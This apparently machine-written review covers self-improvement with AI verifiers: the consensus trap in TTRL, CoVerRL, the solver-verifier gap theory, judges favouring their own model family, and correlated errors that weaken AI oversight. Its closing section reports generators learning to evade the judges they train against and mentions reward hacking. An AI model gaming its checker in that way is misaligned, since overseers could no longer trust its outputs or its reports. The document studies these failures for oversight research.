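| 0 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 97% |
| 1 | 46% | 15% | 38% | 93% |
| 3 | 77% | 6% | 16% | 66% |
| 5 | 93% | 2% | 5% | 27% |

Without the answer key, a developer would see only that the attempts agree more and more, which also happens when the majority is right.

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this the consensus trap in *CoVerRL*. They trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base with TTRL on the MATH training set and used the real answers only to measure the results. Reward accuracy fell from about 95% to 80%, while label accuracy stayed near 70%. Discarding questions with weak majorities improved the labels at first, but the benefit faded as the model's answers became more consistent.

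TTRL still raised that model's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 27.4% to 33.1%, because most of the labels were right. Losing diversity can do more harm on harder problems. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, TTRL lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's chance of solving an AIME 2025 competition problem at least once in 16 attempts from 31.6% to 17.6%, and its single-attempt accuracy from 7.8% to 3.3%.

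### CoVerRL: checking the votes

A popular wrong answer may come from reasoning with a visible mistake. CoVerRL tries to use this by having one model act as both generator and verifier:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to a question, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label.
2. The same model checks up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer. If it accepts more than half of them, the question stays in the training set. Otherwise the system drops it.
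3. The verifier earns a reward for accepting the majority solutions and for rejecting a solution with the least common answer. It checks equal numbers of each.
4. Whenever the verifier rejects a solution, the model writes six revisions and earns a reward for those that reach the majority answer.
5. A single update trains the model on all of these tasks.

With this method, label accuracy rose from 75% to 88% during training, and reward accuracy stayed above 90%. The verifier went from catching about 22% of wrong solutions to catching nearly 50%, and it still rejected only about 5% of right ones.

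Part of the rise in label accuracy comes from dropping questions, which keeps bad labels out of training but doesn't teach the model the right answers to those questions. Suppose the majority answer is right on 70% of questions, and the verifier's error rates apply to whole questions. The early verifier would raise accuracy on the remaining questions to 74%, close to the reported 75%, and the later one to 82%. The rest of the rise to 88% presumably came from a better generator.

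Pan and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average accuracy on the four benchmarks, before and after the model had one chance to check and revise each answer.

| Training | First attempt | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4% | 27.1% |
| TTRL | 33.1% | 33.0% |
| CoVerRL without training the verifier | 33.4% | 33.5% |
| CoVerRL without dropping questions | 34.6% | 36.8% |
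| CoVerRL | 36.9% | 38.7% |

A verifier that received no training added almost nothing to TTRL. Training the verifier also mattered more than using it as a filter. The same network generates and verifies solutions, so learning to check them may also have made it better at writing and revising them.

The verifier's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 55.8% to 81.2%, but it remained poor on the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, the trained model solved 9.8% of problems on its first attempt and judged 48.9% of its solutions correctly. It must therefore have accepted at least about 46% of its wrong solutions. A verifier that rejected every solution would have been right about 90% of the time.

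The verifier could also have learned to recognise popular answers instead of correct ones, since its training labels are based only on how common each answer was. After CoVerRL training, however, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on the mathematics part of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models with its own labels, rose from 58.6 to 70.0, which suggests that the verifier learned more than which answers are popular.

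Balancing majority and minority solutions turned out to be essential. A related method without this balance taught the Llama model to reject nearly every solution, and final accuracy dropped from about 45% to almost zero. The verifier in *RL Tango* also rejected right answers early on, but checking against an answer key revealed the mistakes. When the labels come from the model's own votes instead, a collapse can also corrupt the labels needed to reverse it.

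Each wrong majority answer that passes the filter trains the generator to repeat it and the verifier to accept it. Even with CoVerRL's high overall label accuracy, the model could still become steadily more confident in wrong answers to a small set of questions. The experiment made only two passes through the training set, so it doesn't show what would happen to those questions over a much longer run.

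### Using the verifier where the vote is weak

*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* uses the verifier more selectively. It first measured how much more accurate labels became when the verifier helped to choose them. The gain peaked at over five percentage points on questions where the votes were widely split, and it was close to zero on the others. The method therefore treats questions differently depending on how many of the model's 64 attempts gave the majority answer:

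| Share giving the majority answer | Source of the label | What the question trains |
|---|---|---|
| At least 60% | The majority | Generator and verifier |
| 40% to 60% | The majority | Generator only |
| Below 40% | The most common answer that passes the verifier | Generator and verifier |

In the last group, the model checks each of the five most common answers eight times by substituting it back into the problem. An answer passes if more than half of the checks accept it. If none passes, the system skips the question. On high-agreement questions, the generator also gets a small bonus for solutions that match the agreed answer but are unusually long or short. This bonus is meant to preserve different ways of solving a problem.

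The next table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's average results on six benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy on one attempt | Solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 63.3% |
| TTRL | 32.7% | 51.3% |
| Confidence-conditioned verification | 42.5% | 70.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the real answers | 45.6% | 70.2% |

The new method trains without an answer key, yet its reward accuracy stayed around 80%. TTRL's fell to about 40% late in training.

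When the researchers stopped updating the verifier, its error rate rose above 35% as the generator improved. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was 9.8%, compared with 18.2% when both roles kept learning. They think the generator outgrew the verifier, which stayed at the base model's level. But freezing the verifier also removed training that might have helped the shared network solve problems.

With joint updates, the reported error rate became negligible. This is hard to reconcile with label accuracy of only about 70% and a false positive ratio of about 0.6 at the end of training. One possible explanation is that the error rate was measured against the model's own labels. If so, it fell partly because the verifier learned to agree with the votes.

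The bonus for unusual lengths also accounted for much of the improvement. In another comparison, accuracy averaged over the five benchmarks was 35.8% without the verifier or the bonus, 37.0% with the verifier alone and 42.3% with both. But the run with the frozen verifier kept the bonus and still did badly on AIME 2025, so the bonus may need a good verifier to be useful.

The method's weakest point is that it treats the answers of large majorities as correct labels. These labels are usually right early in training. But in the consensus trap, large majorities form around wrong answers, and the method trains the verifier on those labels without checking them.

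### Open-ended tasks

Voting doesn't work for a short story or a piece of advice, because no two responses are the same. In *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improve a system for such tasks without training any model. They change only the verifier and the harness (the instructions, tools and stored experience around the generator).

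In one system, the verifier is a short program that lists criteria. A fixed language model scores each criterion, and the program combines the scores into one number. The verifier identifies one weakness in the generator's draft, and the generator makes one revision. If the revision scores higher than the draft by a set margin, the system returns it to the user and may store a general lesson from it for later tasks.

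To choose between verifiers, Xu and colleagues build pairs of responses in which one is a deliberately damaged copy of the other. An edit might remove required content or add an unsupported claim. The undamaged version should be better, so the pairs need no outside labels. They then select the verifier with the highest accuracy on its worst type of damage. Suppose one verifier is right on 95%, 95% and 55% of pairs across three types, and another on 80%, 80% and 75%. The first has the better average, but they would choose the second because its lowest accuracy is higher.

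As tasks are completed, a model uses summaries of them to propose new verifiers. A new verifier replaces the old one only if it does better on its worst type, wins more of a separate set of pairs than it loses, and doesn't get much worse on any type. These conditions make it harder for the verifier to drift towards whatever the generator produces. But the pairs can reveal only the kinds of damage that a person or model included in them.

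A larger Qwen model compared the final responses with ones the generator had written without feedback. It preferred the final responses 59.0% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 57.2% for Qwen3.8-27B, where 50% would mean no preference. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, keeping the first verifier throughout lowered that rate for Qwen3-8B from 58.3% to 56.6%. Most of the benefit therefore came from a carefully chosen verifier and a chance to revise, rather than from updating the verifier.

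Larger models also helped the smaller generator by scoring the criteria and supplying comparison responses when the verifier was designed, so the experiment only partly tests self-improvement. The best evidence that the gains are real comes from a test in which GPT-5.6 Luna edited spreadsheets and a program checked the results. Luna got 17 of 75 tasks right with the method and 13 without feedback, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

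Xu and colleagues warn that an evolving verifier can "reinforce its own errors or biases". The same verifier finds a response's weakness, approves the revision and decides whether the system may learn from it, so one bad judgment can make the response worse and also store a misleading lesson that affects later tasks. They suggest independent checks and a way to undo updates.

### Why progress stops when the gap closes

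In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) model how far a system can improve using its own judgments. They call the generator the solver. In their experiments, a model writes 16 answers to each question and scores them. It discards the low-scoring answers and trains on the remaining one to which it assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length.

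The theory tracks two quantities. U_s is the average uncertainty of the model's ordinary answers, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability it gives them. U_v is the same for the answers it selects. The gap is G = U_s − U_v, so here it measures a difference in uncertainty, unlike the usual generation-verification gap, which concerns correctness. The model assumes that the gap drives both quantities down:

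dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here, t is training time, α and β set how fast the solver and verifier improve, and k and b are constants fitted to the data. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b)

If α is greater than β, the solver catches up with the verifier and the gap shrinks exponentially towards b/k. At that point kG − b is zero, so neither quantity changes any more. The solver's final uncertainty is

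U_s(∞) = U_s(0) − α/(α − β) · (G(0) − b/k)

For example, let U_s start at 50 and U_v at 40, with α = 0.3, k = 1 and b = 0. The result depends heavily on how fast the verifier improves:

| β | Final uncertainty of both | Time for the gap to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 35 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 6.9 |

A solver can't get past its verifier's starting level unless the verifier also improves. If the verifier improves almost as fast as the solver, the solver can get much further, though this takes longer.

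The stopping point depends on the assumption that α is greater than β. If the two were equal, the gap would never close and uncertainty would fall forever, which is impossible because it can't be negative. The equations also make the odd prediction that a worse initial solver produces a better final one. If the solver in the second row started at 60 instead of 50, with the same verifier, both would end at 30 instead of 35. This makes the formula hard to trust for comparing different models.

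Exponential curves fitted the measured uncertainty well, with R² above 0.9 in the main tests on small Phi and Llama models. This supports the theory only modestly, because many processes that slow down look roughly exponential over ten rounds of training. The training also directly reduces the uncertainty of the selected answers, so U_v should fall whether or not the verifier is good.

A more serious problem is that low uncertainty doesn't always mean high accuracy. The two were closely linked in most experiments, but not for Phi-3.5-mini on the MATH problems, where lower uncertainty even went with lower accuracy. In some runs, accuracy and uncertainty fell together after several rounds, which would count as successful self-improvement under the equations. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model was learning from wrong answers it was confident about, much as in the consensus trap.

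### Where a fixed verifier leads

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu et al., 2025) studies a model that repeatedly trains on its own outputs after a verifier has removed some of them. The verifier is external and never changes, so one can calculate where the process ends.

The analysis uses linear regression, in which a model estimates the numbers θ that relate inputs x to outputs y. The verifier accepts an example if y is close enough to the prediction from its own value of θ, called its knowledge center, θ_c. The distance between θ_c and the true value is the verifier's bias. Under the paper's conditions, the model's estimate converges to θ_c, whatever the true value is, and a stricter verifier only makes it converge faster.

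The simplest case has a single number to estimate. Suppose the true value is 10, but a small sample of real data has given the model an estimate of m = 9. The model generates many numbers from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 1. The verifier keeps those between a and b, and their average becomes the new estimate:

m_new = m + (φ(a − m) − φ(b − m)) / (Φ(b − m) − Φ(a − m))

φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. The knowledge center here is the midpoint of the accepted range, (a + b)/2. The table shows the estimates for three verifiers, ignoring random noise.

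| Verifier's bias | Accepted range | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 to 12 | 9.00 | 9.28 | 9.60 | 9.94 | 10.00 |
| Mild | 8.5 to 12.5 | 9.00 | 9.51 | 9.97 | 10.42 | 10.50 |
| Strong | 6 to 10 | 9.00 | 8.72 | 8.40 | 8.06 | 8.00 |

With an unbiased verifier, the estimate approaches the true value. With a mildly biased one, it is almost exactly right after three rounds, then overshoots and settles at an error of 0.5. That is still better than the initial error of 1, but a developer who stopped checking after round 3 would miss the later loss of accuracy. With a strongly biased verifier, the estimate gets worse from the first round and ends with twice its initial error.

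The accepted range also needs both a lower and an upper limit. If the verifier rejects low numbers but has no upper limit, the estimate rises indefinitely. Something similar could happen with a judge that penalizes short answers but never long ones, as when Qwen's generators wrote longer and longer code for static judges.

The convergence result assumes that the verifier stays fixed, that each round discards the earlier data, and that the number of accepted examples keeps growing so that random noise disappears. It also assumes that the model can represent the truth, which the theory treats as a single correct value of θ. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that a task like writing may have no such value.

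The simulations of linear regression behave as the theorem predicts, but two experiments with neural networks fit it more loosely. In one, an image generator started with 500 real pictures of handwritten digits and trained for 40 rounds on outputs chosen by a second network. Its error on a standard measure of image quality fell to 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real pictures. Weaker verifiers led to earlier plateaus or worse images, and training without a verifier badly degraded the images.

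In the other experiment, a small language model wrote news summaries, and the verifier kept those closest to human-written ones. The summaries improved for several rounds and then levelled off. Because the verifier relied on these human-written references, the experiment doesn't test improvement without outside labels. A plateau is also weak evidence that a model has converged to a knowledge center, because loss of diversity could cause the same plateau, and nobody can locate an image verifier's center to check whether the model reached it.

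The theorem doesn't cover a verifier that learns from the generator, as in CoVerRL, but the one-number example suggests what could go wrong. Suppose the generator's estimate and the middle of the mildly biased verifier's range move towards each other. They meet at 9.75 if both move at the same rate, and at 9.3 if the verifier moves four times as fast. The meeting point depends on where they start and how fast each moves, but not on the true value. Once they meet, the verifier no longer affects the generator's average, even though both are still wrong.

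## Whether models share the errors of the models they check

Two models that learn from each other can settle on the same mistake, but models built separately by different companies often make the same mistakes too. In large comparisons, almost all pairs of models are wrong together more often than they would be by chance. Choosing a checker from another company reduces the overlap, though often by less than one might hope. If errors become more alike as models improve, a checker can miss fewer errors in total but a larger share of those the other model still makes.

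### Measuring how alike two models are

Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. If two unrelated models are each right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. A measure of shared error has to subtract this expected agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, do so with a measure they call chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

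κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For multiple-choice questions, c_obs is the chance that the two models give the same answer if each picks according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. The expected agreement for questions with m options is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer. The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both pick the same wrong answer if all wrong answers are equally tempting.

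For example, suppose two models each give the right answer a probability of 80% on questions with four options. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65%. If they actually agree 75% of the time, κ is 0.28. A score of 0 means the models are no more alike than their accuracy implies, and 1 means they always agree. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement, which makes sense for oversight because a person comparing them would see that something was wrong.

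### Judges favour models like themselves

Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 hard questions in two forms. They used the multiple-choice form to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. In the other form, the models wrote out their answers, and the judges marked them right or wrong without an answer key. The judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice form and Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41%.

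The more similar a model was to a judge, the more of its answers the judge accepted, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble a good judge. After controlling for accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. The remaining correlation was at most 0.45 for the three largest judges, so better judges seem less biased, though still biased.

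Shared errors can produce this pattern without favouritism. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake, and rejects a right answer whenever it would have got the question wrong. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

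The table shows an example with 100 questions and a judge that answers 80 of them correctly. When both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, which is the average rate in one of Kim and colleagues' datasets.

| | Weaker generator | Better generator |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 90 |
| Right answers that the judge accepts | 55 | 77 |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 9 | 4 |
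| Score from the judge | 64 | 81 |

The judge's scores put the generators 17 points apart, when the true gap is 30. It would give a score of 100 to an exact copy of itself, even though the copy gets only 80 questions right. A real judge can also follow the reasoning in an answer, so it should do better than this judge. But Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results, which would bring them closer to the judge in the example.

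Judges also favour responses from their own model family where no single answer is right. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open families compare pairs of responses, and no model judged its own. The researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's responses. Every family received more support from its own judge than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Testing only whether a judge preferred its own family's responses to other models' responses made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi not at all, mainly because Qwen's responses were better and Yi's were worse.

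Familiar wording may explain much of this preference. On average, judges gave tokens in a related model's text about twice the probability they gave tokens in other models' text, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. These fairly old models had a worse problem with order, picking a different winner in 55% of cases when the two responses swapped places.

Hiding the author's name doesn't do much to stop a judge from favouring its own answers, since the judge can respond to the text itself. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside judges did. Telling the judges who had written each answer weakened the preference by about 8%.

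### What a weak teacher can add

A verifier that supplies training labels can correct only the mistakes it doesn't share with the generator. Goel and colleagues tested a version of this idea by training models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion, across 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing the smaller models' 79.2%.

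Student models gained more on tasks where they and their teachers had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student. A weaker model can therefore be useful because it has learned different things, but the difference in accuracy probably explains most of the raw correlation.

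The students also learned things they would not have learned from correct labels alone. The researchers trained a second copy of each student on the true answers. The students trained by the teachers correctly answered 42% of the test questions that these copies got wrong but the teachers got right.

### Whether errors grow more alike as models improve

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same band. Mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models. If this continues, AI judges will become more biased towards other strong models, and weak models will have less to teach strong ones.

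Kim and colleagues found the same trend with a simpler measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on HELM, a benchmark collection from Stanford, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

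Having the same developer raised two models' agreement rate by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face but only 2 on HELM. Having the same architecture raised it by about 8 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy made a larger difference than a shared developer on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones.

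Some of this similarity may arise because certain questions are hard for every model. Suppose two models get every easy question right, and each independently has a 60% chance of getting a hard one right. If half the questions are hard, each model gets 20% of all questions wrong. Both are wrong on 8% of questions, twice the 4% expected from their error rates alone, even though neither model influences the other and they share no misconception.

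Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with a standard model from educational testing that allows for difficulty:

P(model j answers question i correctly) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here, θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. With this baseline, the unexplained correlation between models shrank substantially, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

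This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the analysis estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same misconception, the question looks hard. OpenAI's models appeared unrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, but correlated once other companies' models were included. On the more varied Hugging Face data, the models still formed clusters that seemed to follow their developers and families more than their subject strengths. The researchers consider this clustering evidence of real similarity.

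A shared error does the same harm to someone relying on a checker, whatever its cause. In the example with easy and hard questions, the second model misses 40% of the first model's errors instead of 20%, even though only question difficulty links the two models' errors. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, because a model trained on different data might catch an error that comes from shared training data but may do no better on a question that is too hard for all current models.

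### From correlation to missed errors

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies how often two models accept the same false claim, which it calls false agreement. For each false claim, let E₁ be 1 if the first model accepts the claim and 0 if it rejects it, and define E₂ the same way for the second model. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the error rates p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models are wrong, so its average is the rate of false agreement, FA.

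The covariance of the two errors is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

Cov(E₁, E₂) = FA − p₁p₂

The correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Solving for FA gives

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the overlap due to correlated errors. Dividing FA by p₁ gives the share of the first model's errors that the second model misses. If both models have the same error rate p, this share is p + ρ(1 − p).

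| Error rate of each model | Correlation | Both wrong | Share of the other model's errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% | 42% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% | 39% |
| 5% | 0.60 | 3.1% | 62% |

If better training moved a pair of models from the second row to the last, fewer undetected errors would reach the user, but the checker would catch only 38% of the other model's errors, down from 58%. With error rates halved, the checker misses a larger share of errors than before if the correlation exceeds 0.39, but the total number of undetected errors rises only if the correlation exceeds 0.84. The correlation of 0.60 is an illustration, and the studies of leaderboards don't show how fast this correlation is rising.

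A verifier can therefore keep pace as measured by the total number of errors it misses, yet fall behind as measured by the share it misses. The total matters most to someone using the outputs, while the share matters more to someone who relies on the verifier to find the generator's faults, because the remaining errors will mostly be ones the verifier can't report.

### Choosing a checker from another family

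Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement on five sets of fixed claims among 15 open models, which came from five families and had 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They read each model's verdict either from its yes-or-no output or with a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether a claim is true. One type of probe compares the average activations for true and false claims, and the other uses logistic regression.

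| Type of probe | Error correlation, same family → different families | False agreement, same family → different families |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.36 → 0.26 | 9.8% → 8.9% |
| Logistic regression | 0.42 → 0.35 | 8.4% → 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families reliably lowered the correlation but barely changed false agreement, partly because two families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Without those two models, mixing families still lowered false agreement by only about one point with the first probe and not at all with the second. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer learns much more from testing a particular pair than from knowing which companies made the models.

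The result may not hold for more accurate models, because independence becomes more valuable as individual errors become rarer. Error rates in this comparison were around 20%, and about half of the false agreement was coincidence. By the formula, if error rates were 1% and the correlation were 0.36, only about 3% of false agreement would be coincidence. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would then remove more than a quarter of all false agreement.

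Replacing the models' outputs with probes of their internal states reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% when both were matched on how often they gave the answer "true". The probes were more accurate but not more independent, because their errors were at least as correlated as those of the outputs.

Model family seems to matter more when a model checks generated solutions than when it checks fixed claims. Lu and colleagues had 21 models judge their own and one another's answers to problems in nine areas. Accuracy rose most when the checker came from a different family and least when a model checked its own answers. Stronger problem solvers were more likely to accept a wrong answer from themselves or a model in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept one from another family.

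One possible reason is that newer models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check by the same model finds few additional errors. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and the older Qwen2.5.

In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models answered medical questions about images, and each verifier then judged the same wrong answers without being told which model had written them. The verifiers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each verifier was in general and how hard each error was to spot.

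A developer could also choose a checker by how it behaves. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares models by how they generate text. Its measure of correlated failure averaged 0.167 for the most similar fifth of model pairs and 0.086 for the least similar fifth. Some of the difference remained after adjusting for capability.

### Finding shared errors without labels

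Computing false agreement requires knowing which claims are false, and agreement alone doesn't show that. For the same reason, OpenAI's comparison of comments on human-written and model-written code couldn't detect a shared blind spot. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72."

A model that accepts two contradictory claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, we can tell that they have made the same error without knowing which claim is false. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is called the consistency floor, because the rate of false agreement can't be lower.

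The floor leaves out shared errors when at least one model answers consistently. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those pairs they also both accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which is consistent but wrong. The actual rate of false agreement is therefore 10%, but without labels those 4 pairs look the same as pairs on which the models agree on the truth.

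After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of their shared errors, depending on the dataset. On the three harder datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models agreed on were false, but the floor was only 2% to 11%.

This method will probably become less useful as models improve. The floor is near zero for models that rarely contradict themselves, however many false beliefs they share. The guarantee fails if both claims in a pair are true or both are false, which can happen when another model writes the pairs.

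### Panels of verifiers

If one checker shares some of a generator's errors, several different checkers might together catch errors that one would miss. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2026) combines many imperfect verifiers in a system called Weaver. The gap is how often the generator produces a right answer but the verifier fails to select it. Llama 3.3 70B wrote many answers to each question, and reward models and judges, none much larger than the generator, scored them. The selected answers were right 87.7% of the time on average, about 14 percentage points more often than the generator's first attempts.

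Weaver gives more weight to verifiers that seem more accurate, and needs true labels for only about 1% of the questions. It estimates accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree, assuming that they err independently once the true answer is fixed:

P(Sᵢ, Sⱼ | Y) = P(Sᵢ | Y)·P(Sⱼ | Y)

Methods that estimate verifiers' accuracy from how often they agree can count shared errors as evidence of accuracy if they wrongly assume that the verifiers' errors are independent, given whether the answer is right. Suppose two verifiers are each right 70% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. They will agree 79% of the time. Two independent verifiers would agree that often only if each were right about 88% of the time, so a method that relied on agreement alone would greatly overrate them.

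Weaver's results are still valid because the researchers compared the selected answers with the true ones. Imperfect weights can be good enough for choosing between answers, but treating the combined score as the probability that an answer is right would be riskier.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, the majority view among 100 people served as the right answer. The number of effective votes is

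n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is 9/4.13, or 2.18. Five such judges would be worth 1.95 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth less than 2.6. Repeated runs of one verifier are a more extreme case, since a flaw that is invisible to every run stays invisible however many votes one collects.

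The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Two standard ways of weighting the votes closed, across four datasets, at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

Using only one judge from each model family didn't help, and left 1.93 effective votes. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike. Some items were ambiguous, so a "wrong" verdict on them may be a minority reading. But a separate test with definite answers gave almost the same number of effective votes.

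Weaver's results are compatible with Kohli's because a panel can be much better than a generator's first attempt and still be far worse than its size suggests. Kohli's comparison with the best judge is also demanding, because finding the best judge requires outside labels.

### Errors that every model makes

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If every model in a group answers a question wrong, choosing among their answers can't produce a right one. Chen proves that the correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to determine how often this happens.

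A small example shows why. Take three models, A, B and C, that are each wrong on half of the questions:

| | Four equally common cases | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First set of questions | All wrong; only A wrong; only B wrong; only C wrong | 25% |
| Second set of questions | None wrong; A and B wrong; A and C wrong; B and C wrong | 0% |

In both sets, any two models are wrong together on a quarter of the questions, as they would be if their errors were independent. Testing models in pairs would therefore not reveal the difference between the sets.

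All 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that they would all fail 2.3%. Marking errors may explain some of the 17 failures. The best model scored only 83.6%, surprisingly low for such an old benchmark, and Chen notes that the answer-extraction program can penalise wordy models.

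Question format also made a large difference. On 79 difficult science questions, the models all failed on 10 when they had to write their own answers, but on none when they were given multiple-choice options. In a wide range of models, at least one will usually pick the right option, even if only by luck. The leaderboard studies used multiple choice, so they may understate how often models fail together on open-ended work.

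Among models of similar accuracy, combining answers from three different models still beat combining three answers from the best one, by 2.7 percentage points on average. But diversity didn't make up for adding weaker models. When Chen had every possible trio from a mixed group of 15 models vote, the result was on average about 10 points worse than the trio's best member on the harder benchmark.

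Other studies find more variety. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 models on six prediction tasks and found that the models were similar, but they rarely all turned down the same person. Changing the prompt also made a single model's decisions vary somewhat. This is reassuring for someone who can apply to many companies using different models, but less so for a developer with one checker, who needs that model to catch the error.

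The amount of overlap also depends heavily on the task. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), most of the ten models had very similar patterns of error across 62 questions, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. Kohli found the opposite, with a model from Anthropic and one from Google forming the most correlated pair. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Forecasters will always share some error because everyone misjudges surprising events, but that applies to people too.

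### When the generator trains against its checker

Most of this evidence comes from models answering or judging fixed questions. Training a generator on a verifier's score could make the two models' errors more alike, even if those errors were quite different at first, because training removes the errors the verifier catches and leaves those it misses.

Suppose a generator makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, and the verifier misses 42 of them, as in the second row of the earlier table. If training removes 80% of the errors that the verifier catches and none of the others, about 54 remain. The generator's error rate has nearly halved, but the verifier now misses 78% of the remaining errors, up from 42%. This happens even without reward hacking. If the generator also learns to produce errors that the verifier accepts, the total number of errors could rise too.

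Replacing the verifier would help only with errors the new one doesn't share. In Wong, Engels and Nanda's coding experiment, when a generator learned to evade one judge, three other judges not used in its training also became less accurate.
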